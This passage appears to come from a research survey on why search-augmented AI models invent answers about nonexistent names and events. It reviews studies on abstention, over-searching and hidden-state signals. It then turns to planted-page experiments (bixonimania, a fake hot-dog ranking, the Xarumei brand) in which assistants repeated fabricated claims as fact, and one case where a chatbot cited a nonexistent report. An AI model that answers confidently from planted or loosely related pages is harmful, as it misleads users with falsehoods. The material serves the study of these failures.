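Comparing names can't separate two people who share a full name. A second identifying detail, such as an occupation or a birthplace, can do so if the detail is distinctive enough. Suppose a search finds n namesakes, and each fits the detail by chance with probability q. The probability that at least one of them fits is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With ten namesakes, a detail that fits one person in five gives a false match 89% of the time, compared with 2% for a detail that fits one in 500. In the MacIsaac case, checking the region would not have helped because both men came from Atlantic Canada. Requiring the articles to describe a fiddler would probably have excluded the other man.

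The user may not supply a second detail. The question about Dock Hill, for example, contains only a name and a type of event. The assistant could ask for a year or a county, but it should not guess one.

*SearchAuditor* offers indirect evidence for this kind of check. One part of the system splits the question into requirements and looks for any that the evidence doesn't support. In a test on 300 failed runs, replacing this part with a general review lowered the share of fully correct audits from 31.7% to 27.7%. Liang and colleagues also used the complete system to write corrections for failed runs on *LiveBrowseComp*. With these corrections, Kimi-K2.6 reached the right answer in 17.4% of its failed runs, compared with 9.4% when it started again. A generic hint to reconsider, placed at the same point as the correction, fixed 5.6%.

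These results cover all types of error, so they don't show how much a second detail helps with similar names. The researchers also applied the system only to runs they already knew were wrong. In ordinary use, the check would run on correct answers too and might reject some of them.

### Showing the matched name

Of the three remedies, stating which entity the answer is about has been tested most directly. The worked examples in *AmbigDocs* mainly showed the model how to pair each answer with a full name. They cut GPT-4's ambiguous answers from 12.0% to 3.4% and its merged answers from 21.0% to 12.8%. The effect depended on the model, and Llama 2 7B gave fewer complete answers with the examples (20.3%) than without them (26.9%). When models did name the entities, they seem to have matched each one to the right answer. Lee and colleagues read 600 replies and found none that swapped the answers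 of two namesakes.

When a question contains an invented name, an instruction to name the subject should tell the model to use the name from the source, as in "The strike at Hem Heath began in March 1984". Otherwise the model could comply by repeating the name in the question, as in "The Dock Hill miners' strike began in March 1984", which hides the substitution. With the source's name in the answer, the user could notice the mismatch even if the model missed it. Software could also print the title of the source page beside the answer, which doesn't rely on the model.

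The reply itself needs to name the entity it describes. Google argued in a Munich court that users could verify a summary through its links, but the court replied that this didn't excuse false statements that readers could understand on their own. Someone who asks about Dock Hill and reads "It began in March 1984" has no particular reason to open the link. If the same sentence named Hem Heath, they would notice that the answer was about somewhere else.

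## Why loosely related pages weaken abstention

A page about Hem Heath contains a date that an assistant can pass off as the date of the Dock Hill strike. Most pages from a failed search only cover mining, strikes or docks in general, and a careful reader would take them as a reason to abstain. But two studies found that models given retrieved text often abstain less than models given none, even when the text doesn't answer the question.

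### Relevant text and sufficient text

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguished whether retrieved text is relevant from whether it is sufficient, two properties that earlier work had tended to merge. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference with a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the web's 404 "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage on what a 404 error is and why it occurs is very relevant but insufficient, because it mentions no laboratory.

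A context C is formally defined as sufficient for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ is plausible given the information in C. This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can apply it while an assistant is working. A′ doesn't have to be true either, so a joke page that dated the Dock Hill strike to 1912 would be sufficient context, but a hundred accurate pages about other strikes would not.

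Annotators labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts to test whether a model could apply the definition. The pairs were deliberately hard, and the context often named the subject of the question without containing the answer. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels on 93% of the pairs. Joren and colleagues then used it to label three larger sets of questions. They left out questions with false premises, so their results concern missing evidence about real things.

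With retrieved text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this fall is desirable, since retrieval is meant to turn abstentions into correct answers. The figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, where the retrieved text was sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. A model that abstained exactly when the text was insufficient would have abstained on 22.6% of them, close to Gemini's 18.6%.

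The results for insufficient context alone are more worrying. On the 52 pairs that annotators labelled insufficient, five models abstained 50% to 73% of the time and gave wrong answers 15% to 40% of the time. Rashtchian and Juan report that the open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no context and 66.1% when given insufficient context. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from insufficient context, because the second figure seems to cover only questions where retrieval failed, and those may be harder.

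The obvious remedy is to abstain whenever the context is insufficient, but with real subjects this throws away correct answers. The larger models were still right on 35% to 62% of such questions, sometimes from memory and sometimes by combining a partial clue with what they knew. Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals, the sufficiency label s (1 or 0) and the model's own estimate c of its chance of being right. A logistic regression turns them into a probability that the answer is wrong:

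$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1c+\beta_2s)}}$$

The assistant abstains when this probability exceeds the developer's limit. Compared with using confidence alone, the method raised accuracy among the answered questions by up to 10 percentage points. For Gemma on one question set, however, the fitted weight β₂ was zero, so the label added nothing. The weights depend on the questions used to fit them. If all of those questions have real answers, the weights will reflect that insufficient context is often harmless, which would be misleading for Dock Hill.

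Google has since taken a different approach, described in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026), in which a group of agents searches repeatedly for sufficient context before answering. This suits questions whose answers are spread over several documents. But no number of accurate pages would provide sufficient context for a question about an invented strike, so such a system needs a limit on its searches and a suitable reply for when it reaches that limit.

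### Abstention with search and without it

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested models on questions that a search should not be able to answer. The researchers, mostly at Apple, assembled 1,188 questions, half of them answerable, and matched the two halves in content and length to make them hard to tell apart by style. They gave every question to nine models, with and without a search tool. The tool returned three Wikipedia passages per search, and the models could search up to ten times.

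A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each reply to an unanswerable question as an abstention or not. Correcting a false premise or asking for clarification counted as abstention. The table shows average abstention rates with and without Hermes3-3B, a small open model.

| Type of question | Example | All nine: no search | All nine: search | Without Hermes3-3B: no search | Without Hermes3-3B: search |
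|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Underspecified | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |
| Overall | | 54.7% | 47.7% | 52.7% | 50.2% |

The paper gives the overall relative fall as 12.8%, or 7.0 points from 54.7%. But the overall rates printed for the nine models average 53.6% without search, so the real fall is nearer six points.

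Hermes3-3B accounts for much of the overall drop in abstention. With search, its abstention on questions with false premises fell from 83.4% to 33.7%. It also had the lowest accuracy without search, answering only 35.0% of the answerable questions correctly, so its high abstention may have reflected a general tendency not to answer, which disappeared once it had search results to use. Among the other eight models, overall abstention fell by only 2.5 points, and abstention on questions with unknown answers didn't fall at all.

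Better evidence comes from another part of the study, where six of the models, not including Hermes3-3B, also used ordinary web search. On average, these six abstained on 52.5% of the unanswerable questions without search, 50.2% with Wikipedia and 46.5% with the web. Each abstained less with the web than without search, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The web also gave the highest accuracy on answerable questions, so a developer who looked only at those would miss the drop in abstention.

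Some individual replies got worse after a search. When asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini without search replied that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named two real lizards, the Australian water dragon and the Chinese water dragon, and described them as predators of the rat, although the question asked what the rat eats. Kimi-K2 first explained that Atlantis has no accepted coordinates, but after one search it gave the latitude and longitude of a rock formation in Mauritania.

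A model can use general knowledge to reject questions like the one about egg-laying tigers, but not a question about a strike at a small pit such as Dock Hill. The study therefore shows that search makes a model less likely to reject false premises it could already reject without search. When an invented name is plausible, the model may have no reason to reject it even without search.

Part of the fall may also come from the labels and the scoring. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) points out that the paper on another benchmark, CLAPNQ, attributed a similar drop to questions that became answerable from the retrieved passages. The same may have happened with a question that Xie and colleagues class as unanswerable, "Where is the star of bethlehem located?" After a search, GPT-4o-mini described the silver star in Bethlehem's Church of the Nativity, which is a reasonable reading of the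 question. The judge also had an extra rule for search, under which a reply that expresses doubt but carries on searching or answering does not count as an abstention. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 84 of 100 replies. Questions about invented names at least avoid the labelling problem, because no retrieved page can make them answerable unless someone has written about the invention.

### More searches, more reasoning and earlier questions

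By over-searching, Xie and colleagues mean continuing to search when it no longer improves the reply. They measure its cost as tokens per correctness (TPC), where a token is a word or part of a word:

$$\text{TPC}=\frac{\sum_q\left(g_q+0.25\,x_q+500\,n_q\right)}{\text{number of correct replies}}$$

For the question at position p in the set, the model generates gₚ tokens, reads xₚ tokens and makes nₚ searches. A correct abstention counts as a correct reply.

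Suppose an assistant receives one question about a real strike and one about Dock Hill. Each question has a 100-token prompt and a 100-token reply, and each search adds 400 tokens to read. If the assistant answers the first question correctly after one search, it uses 100 + 125 + 500 = 725 tokens. If it then searches four times for Dock Hill and invents a date, it uses another 2,525 tokens, and TPC is 3,250. If it had abstained on Dock Hill after one search, TPC would have been 725.

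Search doubled the average TPC from 382 to 765. The true cost is probably higher, because at the prices the paper quotes ($0.60 per million generated tokens and $5 per 1,000 searches), one search costs as much as about 8,300 generated tokens, not 500.

The researchers varied the maximum number of search turns for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, using its built-in search tool. As the limit rose, the model's abstention rate fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at around seven. Average accuracy across answerable and unanswerable questions was 57.4% with no search, 60.9% with up to three turns and 60.1% with up to nineteen, so a limit of about three turns would have kept all of that gain. TPC rose from 722 to 9,120.

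More reasoning made much less difference. Between o4-mini's low and high settings, abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, roughly seven of the 594 unanswerable questions, which could easily be chance. The number of tokens used per correct reply nearly tripled. The paper also finds that abstention falls and accuracy on answerable questions rises from GPT-4o-mini to o4-mini to o4-mini-deep-research, a version built for long investigations that used 38,900 tokens per correct reply. But these models differ in training as well as in how much they search, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

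Earlier conversation also affects abstention, at least for GPT-4o-mini, the only model in this test. The researchers kept the final question the same and put up to eight other questions before it. Abstention on the final question fell when the earlier ones were answerable, and fell further in longer conversations. It held steady or rose slightly when they were unanswerable. The model is therefore less likely to abstain on Dock Hill if the user has first asked about five real strikes, which is a likely order for someone researching local history.

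### Pages that state that something is unknown

A retrieved page can itself give a reason to abstain, for example by saying that historians don't know a date or that a popular story is false. Xie and colleagues call this negative evidence. They grouped the unanswerable questions by what the search had happened to retrieve and calculated how often six models abstained in each group:

| Retrieved documents | Abstention, range across six models |
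|---|---|
| Only positive | 16–20% |
| Mixed, with at least as many positive as negative | 36–57% |
| Mixed, with more negative than positive | 72–84% |
| Only negative | 89–99% |

The paper defines a positive document as one that supports an answer, which for an unanswerable question means a misleading document. In practice the category is probably much wider, because the classifier is prompted only to judge whether a document contains evidence for abstaining, yes or no, and to disregard relevance. A page about coal prices would get a "no", just like a page that gave a false date. The bottom rate of 16% to 20% therefore seems to include many cases where the retrieved pages didn't address the question.

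The table doesn't prove that the documents caused the difference, because the groups may contain quite different questions. Atlantis is a famous puzzle, so many pages discuss the doubts about it. A model may abstain on such a question whatever it reads. A search for "Who was playing when the shooting started?" returns accounts of particular shootings, but models rarely abstained on underspecified questions even without search.

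Still, the result suggests why an invented name is such a hard case. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained negative evidence, even though those questions mostly involve well-known unknowns and misconceptions, which people do write about. People don't write pages saying that an invented event, such as a miners' strike at Dock Hill, never happened. The only evidence is the name's absence from every page, which no single passage can show.

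### Instructions and added documents

Xie and colleagues tried three changes to the instructions and one to the document collection. These are the averages for the same six models that used web search, here searching Wikipedia:

| Change | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warning that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
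| The warning with worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Judging answerability before answering | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Adding documents with negative evidence | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

All three instructions raised abstention above the 52.5% that these models reached without search, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The models also used fewer tokens, presumably because they stop searching once they recognise that a question is unanswerable. The loss of accuracy varied by model. With the warning alone, Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.5 points of accuracy on answerable questions, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct lost none and abstained 16 points more often.

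These gains probably wouldn't carry over in full to invented names. The worked examples include questions about the US president in 2050 and the capital of the moon, which are visibly flawed. More seriously, the instructions for the separate judgement are to treat a question as answerable if searching could address it or if it concerns documented historical events. "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike take place?" looks like that kind of question, so it would probably pass. A second judgement after the search would suit this case better, because it could take into account that no result contains the name.

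For the last row, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write ten short articles for each question, explaining why such information might be unavailable, and added them to the collection. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points. The researchers suggest that the articles ranked too low or that ordinary pages outnumbered them. Because every question got these articles, they would also deny that answerable questions have answers. The method requires knowing the question in advance, and on the open web nobody could write such a page for every name that someone might invent.

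### Why related text encourages an answer

Joren and colleagues suggest that any retrieved text may increase a model's confidence. Their experiments did not test this directly, but it is easy to see how such a habit could mislead. Let p be the probability that a question has an answer, r the probability that a search returns related pages if it does, and r′ the same probability if it doesn't. After related pages come back, the probability that the question has an answer is

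$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)r'}$$

A search engine returns related pages for nearly every query. If a strike has a 50% chance of having happened, and a search would return related pages 99% of the time if it did and 95% of the time if it didn't, finding such pages raises the probability only to 51%. The pages are therefore almost no evidence that the strike happened. A model that behaves as if a search would return related pages only 20% of the time for a strike that didn't happen would put the probability at 83%.

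Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, gave models one document at a time, either unrelated to the question or related but unhelpful. The unrelated documents made models abstain, which is evidence that retrieved text does not always weaken abstention. On trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had failed to answer correctly without a document, it abstained 98% of the time with an unrelated document and 74% with a related one. It gave a wrong answer 2% of the time with an unrelated document and 25% with a related one.

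So adding text does not by itself encourage a model to answer. Related text encourages answers more than unrelated text does, but it doesn't always lower abstention compared with no text. On questions that Gemma had answered correctly by itself, a related but unhelpful document led it to abstain 62% of the time and answer wrongly 30% of the time. The questions were real, but the document lacked the evidence to answer them, and the model seems to have treated it as the only source it should use. An assistant with more freedom to use its memory might behave differently.

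Yeh and Li also examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers. They compared the state at the end of the prompt with and without a document. An unrelated document changed the state a lot, and the larger the change, the more likely the model was to abstain. A related document changed it less. In Llama 4 17B, prompts with unrelated documents formed a separate group by layer 23. Prompts with helpful documents and prompts with related but unhelpful ones overlapped until about layer 35 and never separated fully.

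This suggests that models reject obvious mismatches well but subtle ones badly. A page about tomatoes would probably lead a model to abstain on the Dock Hill question, while a page about a colliery might not. However, the evidence is correlational, because Yeh and Li did not alter the hidden states to see whether abstention changed.

Better search engines may make the problem worse. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, scored passages that don't answer a question by how likely they are to stop a model from abstaining:

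$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{no response}\mid q,p)$$

The model is told to answer only from the passage, so with a perfect model every passage would score zero. Passages near the top of the ranking scored higher than those further down, and adding a second ranking stage raised the scores of the top five. Strict ranking keeps the passages that look most like an answer. For a real subject, this drawback is acceptable because strict ranking finds the right page more often, but an invented subject has no right page to find.

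Another explanation is that models copy from the retrieved passages, which accounts well for the content of the wrong answers. Most wrong answers in the index-hole experiment were partly copied from irrelevant passages. Park and Lee (2024) found a similar pattern with older models in *Toward Robust RALMs*. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to reply "unanswerable" when none of the five retrieved passages contained the right answer. On such questions from Natural Questions, it did so 44% of the time and gave a wrong answer 54% of the time. In one of their examples, a model answered that the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics was Yuval Katzenelson, an Israeli teenager whom a retrieved passage described as the "first prize winner" of something else.

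But copying doesn't explain why the model answers at all. The passage has to contain something of the right type, such as a name for a "who" question or a date for a "when" question. When Setiawan told the three small models to abstain if the passages were insufficient, they almost always did. In a harder condition, Setiawan replaced the answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that telling a model to abstain helps a lot against missing evidence but not against misleading evidence. A loosely related page lies between the two, because it lacks evidence about Dock Hill but each date in it is a possible answer to a question that asks for a date.

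Xie and colleagues offer a third explanation. Since documents mostly record what people know, a model may take an unknowable answer as a sign that it hasn't searched enough. The o4-mini results fit this, because abstention fell as the search limit rose. Another of their results fits less well. When they replaced Wikipedia with C5, a noisy collection of web text without Wikipedia pages, TPC rose 3.6-fold, which they attribute to much more searching. If extra searching alone made models answer, abstention should have dropped, but it was 50.1%, almost the same as with Wikipedia. Perhaps the poor results contained less for models to copy, and this offset the effect.

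None of these explanations requires the model to miss the fact that a question is unanswerable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for that information inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions had no known answer, and others came with passages that lacked the answer. Just before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to each possible word. The researchers took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among words that begin an abstention:

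$$\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A negative Δ means that the model leans towards abstaining, and the sign of Δ matched the eventual reply in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones (mean AUROC 0.811), but it was still zero or above for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then split Δ into contributions from the model's components. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act mostly in the last fifth of the network and are often too weak to reverse the earlier push towards answering. Strengthening the components that favour abstaining made the models abstain more, but on answerable questions as well, and even extreme amplification did not eliminate answers to unanswerable ones. A small classifier that took the components' contributions as separate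 inputs decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of Δ, and it wrongly abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions instead of 32.0%, which shows that the components held useful information that the models used poorly.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes the same gap in models that reason at length before answering. Their reasoning often shows signs that they recognise a question as unanswerable, but they lack the confidence to abstain in the final reply. The model that gave 1729 as the answer to an impossible question about cubes did this.

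This work explains how a model can answer despite internal signs that it shouldn't, but it doesn't show that retrieved text causes it to answer, because Nguyen and colleagues did not run the same questions with and without passages. A direct test would measure Δ for the same invented names with no text, with unrelated text and with loosely related pages. If related pages strengthen the early push towards an answer, Δ should be higher with them than with no text. If they only fail to trigger abstention, Δ should be about the same with related pages as with no text, and much lower with unrelated text.

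## Web pages that present the nonexistent thing as real

In the examples so far, the search never found a page about the Dock Hill miners' strike. Suppose a local humorist writes a blog post about the strike and says it happened in May 1912. An assistant that searches for Dock Hill will find the post, answer "May 1912" and link to it. The answer is false, but it is fully grounded in a source, so it isn't fabrication in the sense used here.

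Most of the remedies described earlier don't help. The post contains the exact name, so comparing names finds no mismatch and an exact text search returns a hit. The post also counts as sufficient context, because that standard requires a plausible answer but not a true one. The assistant has to judge whether to believe the post.

### Data voids

A data void is a query for which few reliable pages exist. *How AI broke search trust and what Google is doing about it*, a post on the search-marketing blog I Love SEO, warns that AI search is vulnerable on these queries because no authoritative source contradicts false ones.

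An invented name is the extreme case, because the first person to write about it supplies everything an assistant can find. Keyword ranking also favours that person's page, since a page containing the whole name scores far above any page about a real strike. The humorist's post would therefore rank first, whereas someone trying to spread a false date for the 1984–85 strike would have to compete with thousands of pages that give the right one.

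Some evidence suggests that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, reports this finding in a working paper cited in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and regularly tests chatbots on false claims, suggests a similar pattern over time. In its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the failure rate was lower in July 2025 than in June, possibly because July had fewer breaking stories that fact checkers had not yet covered.

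Both findings concern false claims about real subjects. Reporters usually fill a void around a news event within days, but a void around an invented strike can last indefinitely because people rarely write pages to say that something never happened.

### How an invention gets a page

Some authors plant false pages to promote a product or to test an assistant. Others write jokes and expect readers to recognise them. An assistant may miss the joke, or the author may hide that the page is a joke, as a BBC reporter did in an experiment described below.

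Language models also write such pages, often because somebody asked for an article and didn't check the names in it. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. According to the account Techdirt republished, the site didn't answer EFF's messages, and then ran a story quoting an executive director, "Jared Cohen", who doesn't exist either. EFF didn't establish how the site produced the quotations, but one of the five experts was called "Sarah Chen", a name that language models are known to use often.

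To study such habits, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, gave nine versions of Claude 30 prompts that each asked for a fictional expert. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name "Elena Vasquez" in about two-thirds of its replies. When they asked for two experts, "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" appeared together in 23% of replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93% of its single-expert replies. The habit has weakened in newer Claude models, and Opus 4.7 named Vasquez in only 10% of its replies.

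The researchers then searched the web for these names and found 460 results that mentioned both Vasquez and Chen. This count doesn't measure how common such pages are, because most of the relevant queries contained both names. A Spanish-language site that used to be a genuine resource on volcanoes now presents Vasquez and Chen as its expert team and credits Chen with eleven eruptions on four continents. A clinic's website lists Vasquez among its staff and uses a stock photograph as her portrait. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that there are real people called Elena Vasquez, but say they found nobody with that name in the stated field at the stated institution.

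The same names also appear in academic archives. Zenodo, a repository run by CERN, gives every upload a DOI, the permanent identifier that scholarly papers carry. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journals that don't exist and found 1,655 papers labeled as coming from them. The papers carried publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of their DOIs were registered in March and April 2026. Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. The researchers stress that they didn't search for her name, but they chose the two journals because both appeared in their earlier collection of papers by such authors.

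Pages like these allow one model's fabrication to become another's source. A model invents a volcano expert, a site publishes her biography, and an assistant that later searches for her finds it. Fabricated citations can spread the same way. South Africa has withdrawn an AI policy that contained fake references, according to Techdirt, and anyone who had searched for one of those papers could have found it listed in a government document. How often assistants use such pages as sources is unknown. Brzozowski and Chung didn't ask any assistant about the names they found, and as of May 2026 the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 papers.

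### What assistants did with planted pages

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and linked it to computer screens. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) about it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" by that April. Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

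None of the replies quoted there casts doubt on the source, although the texts contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. One paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, the assistants first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. This is only partly reassuring, because a question that names the disease lacks the good sources available for ordinary questions about red eyelids.

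She designed the experiment to show how text enters a model's training data. But the replies came within months of the first posts, which is quick for training, so at least some of the assistants probably found the texts by searching. The published accounts don't separate replies based on training from replies based on search, and they include no replies from before the texts appeared.

BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a single page on his own website ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Claude didn't repeat it, but Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that it may just have been slower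 to pick up the page.

Some replies did mention that the page might be a joke. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, Germain then added the words "this is not satire", and the assistants seemed to take the article more seriously. If so, they were treating the page's description of itself as evidence of its honesty, which does not protect against someone who intends to deceive.

Germain is a real person, but the contest did not exist, and he says some of the other journalists in the ranking were fake too. For a second test, he published a list of invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. The host searched for the topic during the *Scientific American* interview, after the BBC had published his exposé, and Google's summary described "Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland" as using hoops to direct traffic.

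The most detailed of these experiments comes from Ahrefs, which has a commercial interest in alarming results because it sells tools for monitoring what AI systems write about brands. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) created a website for Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights, and put 56 questions to eight AI products. He then added an FAQ page of answers and denials to the site and planted three false stories elsewhere. A blog placed the company in "Nova City", a Reddit post placed it in Seattle, and a Medium article placed it in Portland. He then asked the same questions again.

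| Assistant | With only the brand's website online | After the FAQ and the planted stories |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 | Acceptable on 53 or 54 of 56 questions | Cited the FAQ in 84% of answers and repeated planted claims in under 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Replied that the brand doesn't exist | The same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's AI Mode | Often doubted that the brand existed | Repeated the Medium and Reddit stories as fact |
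| Perplexity | Failed about 40% of questions, confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi | Repeated planted claims as fact |
| Grok 4 | Mixed correct answers with invented craftsmen and stones | Repeated planted claims as fact |
| Copilot | Coped with neutral questions but invented details on leading ones | Blended all three stories |

Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37% to 39% of their answers. Gemini had earlier replied that the brand might be fictional, but it later described a nine-person company in Portland without mentioning any doubt. The Medium article was particularly effective. It was written as an investigation that exposed the Nova City story as false, then presented new inventions as the corrected facts, and Gemini rejected the Nova City story but accepted the Portland one.

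Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* raises several objections. By its count, 49 of the 56 questions assumed something false. The FAQ withheld most details, while the planted pages gave names and numbers that fitted the questions. An assistant also had no reason to treat Xarumei's website as official, since the company was invented too. Claude apparently never read the website, so its perfect record may not reflect scepticism about what it found.

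These objections weaken the experiment as a lesson for real brands, but they make it more relevant to nonexistent entities. If Xarumei doesn't exist, even ChatGPT's good answers were partly wrong. When asked about a lawsuit, it replied that according to the official FAQ the company had never faced one, which still implied that the company was real. A better answer would have added that nothing outside a few recent pages shows that Xarumei exists. In the second round, Makosiewicz noted only which answers repeated the planted stories and which used the FAQ, so his results don't show how many included such a caveat.

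### Counting origins instead of pages

Several pages that agree are good evidence only if their authors didn't get the claim from the same place. Suppose that four sites mention the Dock Hill strike. Each would do so with probability *a* if the strike were real and *b* if it were invented. Suppose also that there is a probability *c* that all four repeat one source, in which case either all of them mention the strike or none does. If the strike was real with probability *p* beforehand, the probability after finding *k* such pages is

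$$\frac{pA}{pA+(1-p)B},\qquad A=ca+(1-c)a^k,\quad B=cb+(1-c)b^k$$

With p = 0.5, a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, four independent pages raise the probability from 50% to 99%. Four copies of one page raise it only to 75%, the same as a single page. A 10% chance of copying lowers the 99% to 89%, so an assistant that isn't sure where its pages got their information should be much less confident than if the pages were independent.

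The evidence that assistants fail to make this distinction is thin. Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment*, a marketing agency's account of its own case, describes how one critical review from 2018 spread to several directories. AI systems then repeated the review's claim about high staff turnover 67 times in answers about the agency. Seer believes the models treated the copies as corroboration, which is plausible, but the agency didn't test whether a single copy would have had the same effect. The case also involves a real firm and a real review, rather than something nonexistent.

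At least one assistant has traced a claim to its origin. When Gizmodo pressed ChatGPT for real data on hot-dog-eating journalists, ChatGPT replied that the information came mainly from "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to Germain's page. The BBC article explaining the trick had already been published by then.

An assistant could look for shared origins by checking whether pages use the same phrases, repeat the same unusual figures or link to the same source. This would catch the copied review but not Xarumei. One man wrote all three planted stories, but they looked independent because they gave different cities and different accounts of the founder. That disagreement was itself a clue, since pages about a real company seldom disagree about which city it is in. An assistant could have reported the conflict instead of choosing one version.

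Invented experts are an even harder case. Two website owners who have never met can each ask Claude for a volcano expert and publish a page about Elena Vasquez without copying each other, because Claude tends to invent the same name. An assistant would do better to look for evidence that only a real career would leave, such as a listing on the university's own site.

### Weighing who published the page

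Some assistants already take the source of a claim into account. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots with web access. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. Most of the stories distorted real events rather than describing things that do not exist. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. In one case, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

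The AI summaries that appear above search results debunked the stories more often than not, but they failed to challenge them more often than ordinary search results did, and the chatbots failed least often. The comparison with search results is approximate, because NPR counted a results page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

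The sources a chatbot retrieves seem to affect how well it checks claims. NPR found that state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's responses when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. In NewsGuard's July 2025 test, some chatbots gave hoax sites the same weight as authoritative fact checks. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models checked claims much better when researchers gave them selected evidence, and that extra reasoning improved their scores only slightly. But nobody can select such evidence in advance for an invented name, because no reliable pages about it exist.

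A fabricated page can also gain credibility from its apparent source. Osmanovic Thunström gave her lead author a post at an invented university because she expected AI systems to treat universities as credible. Makosiewicz chose Reddit because assistants cite it often. The fake journal papers have genuine DOIs from a repository run by CERN, but that doesn't mean anyone at CERN has read them. Bixonimania even reached a peer-reviewed journal, where other researchers cited one of the preprints and described the condition as an emerging one, so an assistant that used only peer-reviewed journals could still have found it.

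A chatbot may cite a report that does not exist. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a 2025 report in the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated it. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

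In these cases, the assistant needs to check the claim with the organisation named in it. The magazine's archive would have no such report, and EFF could confirm that it employs no Sarah Chen. For the fake papers, the DOI records show when each was registered, and Crossref, the registry, has no entry for either journal. These checks take little effort, but they work only when a claim involves a real institution that keeps records, and the humorist's post about Dock Hill might name none.

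### Published debunkings

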